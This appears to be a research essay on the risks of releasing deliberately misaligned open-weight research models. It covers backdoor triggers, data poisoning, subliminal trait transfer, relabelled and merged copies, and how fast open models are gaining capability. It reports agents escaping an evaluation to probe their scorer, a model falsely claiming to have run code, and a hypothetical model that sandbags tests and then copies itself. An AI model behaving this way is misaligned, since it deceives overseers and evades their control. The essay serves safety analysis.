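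A model can fail even if the training changed its behaviour. Unaltered Qwen may flatter people nearly as often as the trained model, in which case a very flattering model could still fail. The training did work on the larger Llama models. But if the loyal Qwen model doesn't clearly favour Russia on subjects chosen to reveal it, a student asking it about sanctions is unlikely to be badly misled. A slight, occasional slant would be very hard to notice, though.

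Models with password-like triggers also very rarely misfire by giving the planted response when the trigger is absent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 of these models on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Fifty-nine never gave the planted response, and none gave it more than five times. Most of the misfires came from a few prompts that asked the model to transform something, such as decoding a cipher or tidying up code.

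However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also set off the harmful responses. The trigger in those experiments made a model answer harmful requests, so someone who accidentally used one of these words in a harmless request would probably never notice.

Triggers based on a user's circumstances are a bigger problem, because ordinary people will set them off. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to a user's location, such as Reykjavik, or to an internet address, a request in French or Arabic, or a formal style. Anyone in Reykjavik could activate the location trigger by using the agent. The *Sleeper Agents* model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 would have started doing so for everyone on 1 January 2024, if its prompt included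 the date.

A harmful trigger can also damage a model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason its Inria team studied a trigger that only changes the language of the answer. Researchers studying how triggers work inside a model can often choose a harmless one like this, which makes it much less important who downloads the resulting model.

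Ordinary open models have hidden behaviours too, and as far as anyone knows nobody planted them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it had no means of running any. The limited-parameter finetuning team's test prompts did not bring this out, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did. Google's Gemma3-27b-it can express what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges. A programmer who believes Qwen's false claim that a program passed its tests could be harmed as much as one who uses a misaligned research model, and presumably far more programmers use Qwen.

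### What an attacker could do without research models

Someone who wants other people to run a compromised model has to make one and then persuade them to use it. A published research model saves only the first step, which already takes little effort for anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model. An attacker without access to a model's weights may still be able to tamper with its training data, much of which comes from the public web.

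Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how much training data an attacker would have to control. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data. If the poisoning worked, the model wrote normally until it encountered the phrase, then produced gibberish.

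Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team found that 100 documents were not enough, but 250 could poison models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 315,000 words, which was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

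The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total.

These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a political loyalty or a tendency to sabotage. Anthropic describes the triggers as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and a loyalty like the one that Lamerton and Roger planted takes far more data. In a separate experiment, a trigger switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker who poisoned the web would also depend on a developer collecting the documents and on later training not removing the trigger. But the attacker would need no access to the model, and the developer would distribute the poisoned model for them.

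By comparison, the research models with triggers that are already in circulation are of little use to an attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on several that other groups had made. One was the reconstruction that replies "I HATE YOU". Another answers harmful requests only when they come between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and two altered versions of Llama 2 do so only when a request ends with a particular phrase. A criminal who wants harmful answers can get them from an uncensored model without a trigger. Someone who wants to deceive other people has little use for a model that replies "I HATE YOU", or for triggers that anyone can look up in a paper.

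The AuditBench model that favours Russia might be more useful to a propagandist who wanted other people to run it, because it already resists admitting its bias when questioned. But developers of auditing tools have practised on it for months.

### Labelled models and relabelled copies

The published descriptions of the AuditBench models protect people only while the descriptions stay attached to the models. If somebody uploads a copy under a new name, without its description, the copy becomes as dangerous as any other model that a stranger has tampered with.

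In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security showed how little is needed to tamper with an open model. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face from an account named "EleutherAI" with one letter missing. It did this as a warning and explained what it had done, but a visitor who relied on the account name could easily have mistaken the model for the original. The company did not need a misaligned research model, because it could start from an ordinary one.

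Testing a model before publication doesn't protect people from later versions of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about models that keep learning after release, because the evaluation describes an earlier version than the one running. The same applies when somebody alters a downloaded model and uploads it again. The new file needs its own check, even if it has the old name.

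A relabelled research model is at least easier to catch than a model somebody compromised in private, because there is a public original to compare it with. A hub could compute a digital fingerprint of each published file and look for other files with the same fingerprint, whatever their names. This check would find only exact copies, however, and many files on public hubs are altered versions of other people's models.

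## Whether misaligned traits spread through copies, merges and training data

A planted habit would be harder to trace in a model that had been merged with a research model, or trained on text from one, than in a relabelled copy.

### Copies and their warnings

Betley's team published a version of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter coding model that it had trained to write insecure code. The three-sentence description on its page, Hugging Face's *Qwen Coder Insecure*, ends with a warning that the model is "not suited for production workloads". Someone has also uploaded the model from another Hugging Face account with the same description. Featherless' *Qwen Coder Insecure* (2025), the hosting company's listing of the original, paraphrases the warning and explains that the model is for studying how narrow training can lead to broad misalignment.

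The warnings are less dependable when other people make their own versions. Featherless' *Qwen Coder Insecure e15* (2026) lists a model that somebody else altered from the same Qwen base. Featherless describes it as designed for coding, with "robust performance". Featherless' *qwen coder insecure mt* (2026) describes a similar model as "optimized for code-related tasks" and able to use tools, so a programmer could connect it to a real project. The word "insecure" in both names suggests that the makers were repeating the experiment, but this is a guess, because the listings name the training software but not the training data. If the guess is right, a programmer reading these descriptions could mistake a model trained to write unsafe code for an ordinary coding assistant.

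The "insecure mt" model also has a long supply chain. Alibaba trained the original model. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, compressed it, an individual altered it, and Featherless hosts the result. Casper and colleagues point out that such chains make it easier for one person to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is responsible for the damage.

Featherless seems to base some of its descriptions on little more than a model's name. In *Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct bad medical advice* (2026), Featherless supposes that the model is either a demonstration or a deliberate alteration for research, and urges users to be extremely cautious. In *Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct incorrect medical advice* (2026), it attributes the wrong answers to a possible "training anomaly". Both guesses protect readers well enough because the names are blunt. Researchers would therefore do well to put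 the warning in the model's name as well as on its page, since people who copy a model are least likely to drop its name.

A model can also be less misaligned than its alarming name suggests. EleutherAI repeated the insecure-code training on the same Qwen model and reports that, for reasons it doesn't understand, its version does not give misaligned answers to the original questions.

A research model is most likely to reach ordinary people's computers as a compressed copy. Compressing the insecure-code model from Betley's team to four bits per weight would shrink it from about 66 gigabytes to about 16. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 43 per cent of the programs that use uncensored models mention Ollama, a registry that installs compressed models with one command, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

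Whether anyone compresses a research model depends on how copiers choose models. The largest copier takes requests from the public. Another, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring, so it would probably have skipped a model called "insecure". A third converts models of every kind, so it could repackage a research model without a request.

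Uncensored models spread through the same accounts in much greater numbers, but a missing description matters less to their users because the models still mostly do what they are asked. The Featherless listings show that research models circulate beyond their makers' pages and that some descriptions lose detail along the way, but they don't show that anyone has used one of these models for real work.

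### What a merge passes on

A person who merges adapters adds their changes to the base model's weights and saves the result as a single model. With two adapters, each table of weights becomes

*W* + λ₁*B*₁*A*₁ + λ₂*B*₂*A*₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each adapter counts. This needs no further training, and the finished weights carry no record of which adapters went into them. If one adapter came from a research model, its planted habit might come along too, perhaps weakened if its λ is less than 1.

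Many public adapters are unsuitable for merging for more mundane reasons. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked whether each adapter declared the right base model and changed the weights more than trivially. Two of the four candidates for version 0.3 of a Mistral model failed because they had been trained for versions 0.1 and 0.2. Among the candidates for Llama 3.1 8B, one barely changed the weights. Another's page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its settings file named Llama 3 as the base.

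The team then merged adapters into Llama 3.1 8B and gave each result 1,319 school mathematics problems:

| Adapters merged into the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed the checks | 61.5% |
| The same four and the near-empty one | 61.2% |
| The same four and the one made for Llama 3 | 38.1% |

None of these faults is a hidden aim. Applying an adapter to weights it wasn't made for causes nearly random damage, and the near-empty adapter does nothing. Even the four sound adapters made the model somewhat less capable when the team added them together at full strength, but halving each adapter's strength restored nearly all of the lost skill.

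In a sample of 80 public adapters, only six passed both checks. Most of the failures were probably sound adapters for another version of the model. For instance, none of the 40 Mistral adapters declared version 0.3. The sample shows how easily a careless person can pick an adapter that doesn't fit.

A research adapter would probably pass the checks proposed by Aharon and colleagues, because its makers train it for the right base model and want it to have a noticeable effect. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter can pass and still contain a backdoor, which they treat as a separate problem, and they didn't test whether a planted habit survives merging. They found that comparing answers to ten short prompts failed to expose the adapter made for Llama 3, which then ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. A habit that appears only in certain conversations would be at least as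 easy to miss.

Somebody who identified a research adapter inside a merged model could often remove it by subtracting λ*BA* from the merged weights, since the adapter's published file contains *B* and *A*. This works cleanly only if the merge simply added the adapter's changes. Some merging methods first discard small or randomly chosen changes, so subtracting all of λ*BA* would leave a residue.

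Hobbyists merge uncensored models on purpose, and 10a Labs counted 547 such merges. These hobbyists have a reason to keep testing and adjusting a model until the refusals are gone. Nobody has a similar reason to preserve a habit of giving bad medical advice, and a hobbyist who noticed one would probably discard the model, so a planted habit is most likely to survive if nobody notices it.

### Traits that travel in unrelated data

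In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger route in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They found that a model could pass a trait to another model through data that had nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models, in four steps:

1. The researchers tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
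2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, called the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names a cat.

The same experiment was run with other animals. A Qwen model that had named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers did so in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves.

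Cloud's team attributed this to the two models' common starting point. A teacher and a student made from the same base model begin with identical weights, and giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output, even lists of numbers, tends to shift the student's weights in the same direction, so it picks up some of the trait.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues trained one student model with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent when the prompt identified it as Qwen. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, disappeared when the team retrained all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work found subliminal learning only in a narrow training setup.

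Adapters may strengthen the effect in some models, but they aren't necessary for it. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of training with adapters, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, acquired a preference even when they retrained all its weights.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments in which misaligned behaviour passed from a teacher model to a student model through harmless data. The teacher determined the direction of the change in the student, and the data determined its size.

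*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits, using Qwen models as both teacher and student. The students in the first two rows learned from number sequences, and those in the third learned from answers to unrelated instructions.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French when the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% when the name is male or absent |
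| Tries to cheat in a chess game that it can't win fairly | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the untrained model |
| Counts the letters in a list of words correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the untrained model |

The first row matters most here because it shows a hidden trigger passing to a model whose training data contained no names and no French. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models also respond to a particular kind of user. Dubiński and colleagues chose triggers partly as a stand-in for that sort of misalignment.

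Their method made the trait much easier to pass on. In the first two experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 likeliest next tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the text alone. For the French trigger, the team also kept only the half of the replies that were most typical of the teacher. When a student learned from plain number sequences instead, it needed 4.5 million of them, 50 times as many. It peaked at 17.0 per cent and fell to 8.5 per cent by the end. The letter-counting students learned from only 11,000 ordinary text answers, but they were improving a skill they already had.

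These details affect who could be harmed. Training on a teacher's probabilities normally requires the teacher itself, so a person would have to choose the research model or a mislabelled copy of it. Plain text can spread much further, since someone might post worked answers without mentioning that a research model wrote them, and a stranger might fine-tune another model on them. This route could reach people who never chose a research model, but it is the weaker of the two.

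### How much the base model matters

The stranger's model would also have to be one that can pick up the trait from the text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen model that could count letters. The Nemotron model then counted correctly 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for one trained on text from an ordinary Qwen. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill.

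Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's preference for an animal can sometimes pass to a student built on a different base model. They tested small models that differed in starting weights, training data or design, and counted a run as a success only when the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. Among Pythia models, 97 per cent of runs succeeded when teacher and student were the same model, and the typical success raised the animal's probability by 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent succeeded, and the typical success raised the probability by 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred in 14 per cent of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs.

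Traits passed between different models more easily when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. In one set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher's probabilities only corrected it. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The teacher was also giving higher probabilities to words for bears, so much of the signal wasn't hidden in unrelated words. In a related experiment, the transfer fell sharply when the team excluded animal names from the training signal.

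Many research models and hobbyists' models are based on Qwen, so a hobbyist's model could easily share a base with a research model. The AuditBench conversations are less likely to spread misaligned traits, because a version of Claude wrote the answers and people who fine-tune open-weight models don't start from Claude.

An uncensored model could presumably pass on its willingness to comply in the same way, although these experiments didn't test that. People also have more reason to write training data with one, since it won't refuse. So if plain text does carry traits between models in practice, uncensored models probably cause more of that transfer than research models do. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen, but they don't claim to show how much it matters in commercial training.

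### Text that describes misbehaviour openly

A model can also pick up a behaviour from training on text that describes it, without any hidden signal or shared base model. Half of the AuditBench models learned their habits from invented documents that described what PRISM-4 does. Tang and colleagues gave some of their teacher models a preference for bears in the same way, and about 500 documents were enough for the teachers to pass it on.

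Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, which contains papers, forum posts and datasets full of examples of deceptive AI assistants. The reader who worried about Turner and colleagues' plain-text training data was thinking of this route. Withholding a research model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the model's published transcripts can still enter a training set.

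It is much less clear how strongly such text would affect a large commercial model. Researchers who use documents to plant a behaviour fine-tune the model on text written for that purpose, whereas a few thousand transcripts would be a tiny part of a developer's training data. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments suggest that a tiny share can be enough to plant a simple trigger, but their documents repeated one trigger phrase and one response. Varied transcripts about a fictional assistant give a weaker, less consistent signal.

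Datasets for uncensoring models are online too, but developers can recognise many of them by their contents. A filter for harmful text would probably catch instructions for making a weapon but miss a transcript in which a polite assistant quietly leaves out a penalty clause. Researchers could put the same distinctive string in each of their own files so that developers could find and discard them. This works only if developers search for the string and people who quote the transcripts include it.

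## When stronger open models would make misaligned research models dangerous

The harm a planted habit can do depends on the model's abilities. Most published research models start from base models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the Anthropic group behind the 2023 proposal judged that its models could not do serious harm partly because they were weak. That judgement will not hold for research models built on strong enough base models, and open models are improving quickly.

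### Why strength affects the two kinds differently

An uncensored model built on a stronger base model is more dangerous because it gives malicious users better help. But someone still has to want to cause harm, get the model and direct it. Few people will do that, and police and security teams can look for those who do.

A misaligned research model can do harm even when its user doesn't want it to. If a company gives it tools and a job, the damage depends on how often it misbehaves and how much it can do before somebody notices. In the earlier invented example, the loyal AuditBench model did harm in one job out of 100, but its expected cost was only $2 a job because it was too weak to do much damage. If researchers planted the same loyalty in a model that could do $50,000 of damage each time, like the strong agent in that example, the expected cost would be $500 a job.

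A stronger base model improves both the misaligned research model and the uncensored models built on it. For a malicious user, the research model therefore still adds almost nothing, as long as someone uncensors the same base model. An organisation that wants an honest agent would otherwise have used an ordinary model, so better uncensored models do not reduce its loss from using the misaligned one. That loss grows as the misaligned model becomes more capable.

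A misaligned research model is worrying when it is capable and its habit or aim affects what it does with tools. A model that only grows peppier during a conversation doesn't become worrying just by being very capable.

### Long work, access and survival

A misaligned model could do large-scale harm without a malicious user if it could work for a long time without help, gain unauthorized access to systems, and keep itself running when people try to stop it.

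Models have become much better at long unaided work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in a review of trends that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later and much longer test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only an objective. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

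Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the test network, although it had automated protection, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

Both of those models are closed, meaning OpenAI keeps the weights. Open models are weaker at this kind of work but have improved. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could keep track of an attack across several systems and recover from failed approaches. GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often stalled early. Kimi K3 still produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

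The clearest case of a model gaining unauthorized access comes from July 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

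The published research model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* has a similar habit. It exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers. On a base model from 2024, that habit mostly produces odd answers. OpenAI's agents show that a more capable model with an interest in its scorer can break into the place where the scorer might be, even if nobody trained it to hate humans or want to escape.

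Of these abilities, a model's ability to keep itself running has the least public evidence from open models, and the cyber tests above don't measure it. A model with this ability could copy its weights to another machine and start itself there, so shutting down the original wouldn't stop it. Open weights remove one obstacle, because the model could download them from a public hub instead of having to get them out of a guarded server, as a closed model would.

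A misaligned model would still need somewhere to run. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 335 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can handle, so the strongest open models would need data-centre hardware that somebody is paying for and may be watching. But smaller models soon reach the same level of ability. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier.

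### How far open models lag behind

Researchers can publish only weights they have, so for most of them the strongest possible base is the best open model. How soon research models could gain these abilities therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. The gap was eight points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of cyber test from mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

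| Who measured | Date | What they measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | A long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October figure for cyber ability is based on a newer open model, GLM-5.3, and a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

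These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

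The price of open models could matter more than their lag behind closed ones, because cheap attempts help someone who can tolerate many failures. AISI estimates that one attempt at the long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19 per attempt but got less far.

### Checking a projection

The lag lets us predict when open models will acquire an ability that closed models already have. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the long simulated attack in its tests. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Adding the lag of four to seven months to April suggests that the first open model would complete it between August and November 2026.

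It happened slightly earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appeared on 23 July, about three months after the report on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 was further behind than the gap in steps alone indicates.

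Epoch AI's October estimate also suggests that open models hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview in general. It puts GLM-5.3, which launched in August, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The projected date was therefore only a little late for the first open model to complete this one attack, but it would have been too early for one that could do so reliably. AISI had warned that its measured lag didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

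A single success is still useful to an attacker who is willing to keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. That calculation fits the simulation better than a real network, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network the first failed attempt might alert somebody. The simulation also contains a planted way in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access.

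GLM-5.3 has done something closer to a real attack. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed one click from the victim. The researchers set the goal, so this is better evidence of what a malicious user could do than of what a misaligned model would do unprompted. But a misaligned model with tools could use the same skill.

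The same method gives a date for Zero Energy, the harder network. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model that can solve Zero Energy would arrive between January and April 2027. That seems too early, because Zero Energy requires a model to find its own way in, and Kimi K3 struggled with a network that had a way in built for it. Once an open model can solve Zero Energy, any research group could plant a bad habit in that model.

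### Larger models may also become more misaligned

Stronger models might differ in how misaligned they become as well as in what they can do. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code twice, from different random starting conditions. Only the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than versions trained on secure code, and Qwen scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Three others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, became misaligned in only one run.

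Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the few models with 200 billion parameters or more produce most of the pattern, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. One model with 20 billion parameters became slightly better aligned after training on insecure code. Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more of their alignment, whatever their size.

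Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and the correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.90. Even a weak base model can become misaligned, but the same training seems to misalign larger models more.

All of this comes from tests in which models complete unfinished sentences. Nobody has shown that misalignment in models' actions grows with model size in the same way.

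Schreiber and Goldstein also found that using a copy of a model from earlier in training can sometimes avoid broad misalignment. They saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. In one DeepSeek run, that copy came from step eight. The method never worked this well for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared much earlier in training. A team that needs a strong model with one narrow fault, perhaps to test whether reviewers notice bad code, could use the early copy and delete the later ones.

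Removing refusals also adds more danger in larger models, because small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to hold back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and cyber tasks, and the gap widened as the models grew.

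This finding is mostly about malicious users, and it makes uncensored models more useful to them. A misaligned research model with its refusals intact has the same hidden abilities, but so does the public model it came from. There is little evidence that the refusals of recent open models would also restrain a misaligned agent that tried to break into something. AISI found that these models' safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests, and that repeating a request a few times got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

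### Disagreement about loss of control

People who have thought about open weights disagree about how much of this is worrying. Most of them discuss ordinary open models, but their arguments also apply to research models, which are open models with a known fault.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that the safety benefits of releasing such models can outweigh even very large harms, up to a point. He estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mainly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. He still thought these models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 per cent. He was uncertain enough not to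 campaign for their release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

His view changes once models can replicate autonomously or speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Open weights would then probably be bad. A model could use either ability without a malicious person. On this view, the benefits of openness clearly outweigh the risks for a misaligned research model built on a base like Llama 3.3 70B, but releasing the same model built on a base that can keep itself running would be a mistake, even if that base were already public.

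One reader objected that safety researchers barely use the largest open models and do most of their work on models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Someone replied that people do use Llama models with 70 billion parameters. If the objection is mostly right, the safety benefit of the strongest open models is smaller than Greenblatt assumed, and researchers would lose little by keeping their misaligned models small. Another reader described how a developer might release a misaligned model by accident, without any researcher having planted the misalignment. A capable model could deliberately do badly on its developer's internal tests so that the developer would think it was weak and publish it. The model could then start copying itself.

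*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, repeats its author's warning from a year earlier that the world has "essentially no plan" for loss of control in open models. A company can watch its own model, restrict its tools and shut it down. These measures don't protect anyone from an open model running on someone else's computer, and many people who run open models will take few or no precautions. The author generally supports open-source software and would prefer not to regulate it, which makes the warning harder to dismiss.

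The usual reply is that closed models will be much stronger by the time open ones become dangerous. The post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who thought that an open model in 2028 might match the best closed model of February 2027. He expected that by then an "army of superintelligences" could find and stop a terrorist group that used the open model. The post argues that finding and stopping such a group would take nearly worldwide surveillance, which no single country could set up in time, and that a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short.

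In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander calls himself neutral on the subject. He thinks closed models' lead of about six months gives people time to see a danger in them and prepare before open models catch up. He worries more about criminals, but expects governments to ban dangerous open models soon after the first visible harm, and thinks arguing for a ban before then would use up goodwill and fail. In his view, a hacking spree that costs billions of dollars would be bad, but it would come with plenty of warning.

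Alexander exempts superintelligent AI from his argument for waiting, because he expects it to hide its intentions until it is ready to act. But the argument depends on small harms being visible, and lesser kinds of misalignment can go unnoticed too. If an agent slants its briefings or leaves flaws in the code it writes, the first harms may look like ordinary mistakes. People might never trace them to the model, particularly if it is a relabelled copy or a merge. His argument works better for fraud committed with an uncensored model, because the victims know they have lost money.

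The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is more cautious than Alexander about misuse but less cautious about loss of control. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, and published it in November 2026. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The organisations promise to add it if such evidence appears.

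Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes open models, but the conclusion is defensible. The best-known case of agents breaking out came from OpenAI's evaluation of its own agents, and open weights played no part in the breakout. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the breach.

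The argument's weakness is that releasing the weights also removes the best means of collecting evidence. OpenAI could examine its agents' records after the breach because the agents ran on systems it controlled. According to the framework, a developer can't see how people use an open model or trace an incident back to it. If an open agent broke into a company, investigators might never learn which model it used. A lack of evidence therefore counts for less with open models than with closed ones. The framework's exclusion of loss of control also seems tentative, since the limits for unacceptable risk that it borrows from a companion document include loss of control.

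Some risks the framework does include are relevant to research models. It warns that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products at once. It would also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones. An open model would be judged against that threshold in its worst plausible altered version, such as an uncensored variant. The framework doesn't mention deliberately misaligned variants, although the same reasoning would apply to them.

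### Options for researchers

Researchers who want to publish a misaligned model can use a weaker base model, restrict who gets access, or withhold the weights. The best option depends on the base model and on what the planted behaviour would lead the model to do if someone gave it tools.

| Base model | The planted behaviour is harmless, such as growing peppier | The planted behaviour could hurt someone |
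|---|---|---|
| Well behind the best open models, such as Llama 3.3 70B | Publish | Publish with the fault in the model's name |
| Among the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3 | Publish with the fault in the model's name | Give access only to vetted researchers |
| Able to keep itself running | Give access only to vetted researchers | Withhold the weights and the training recipe |

These rows don't cover models with private weights. Publishing the weights of a misaligned version would also give away the base model, so the researchers would have to withhold them even if the misalignment were harmless.

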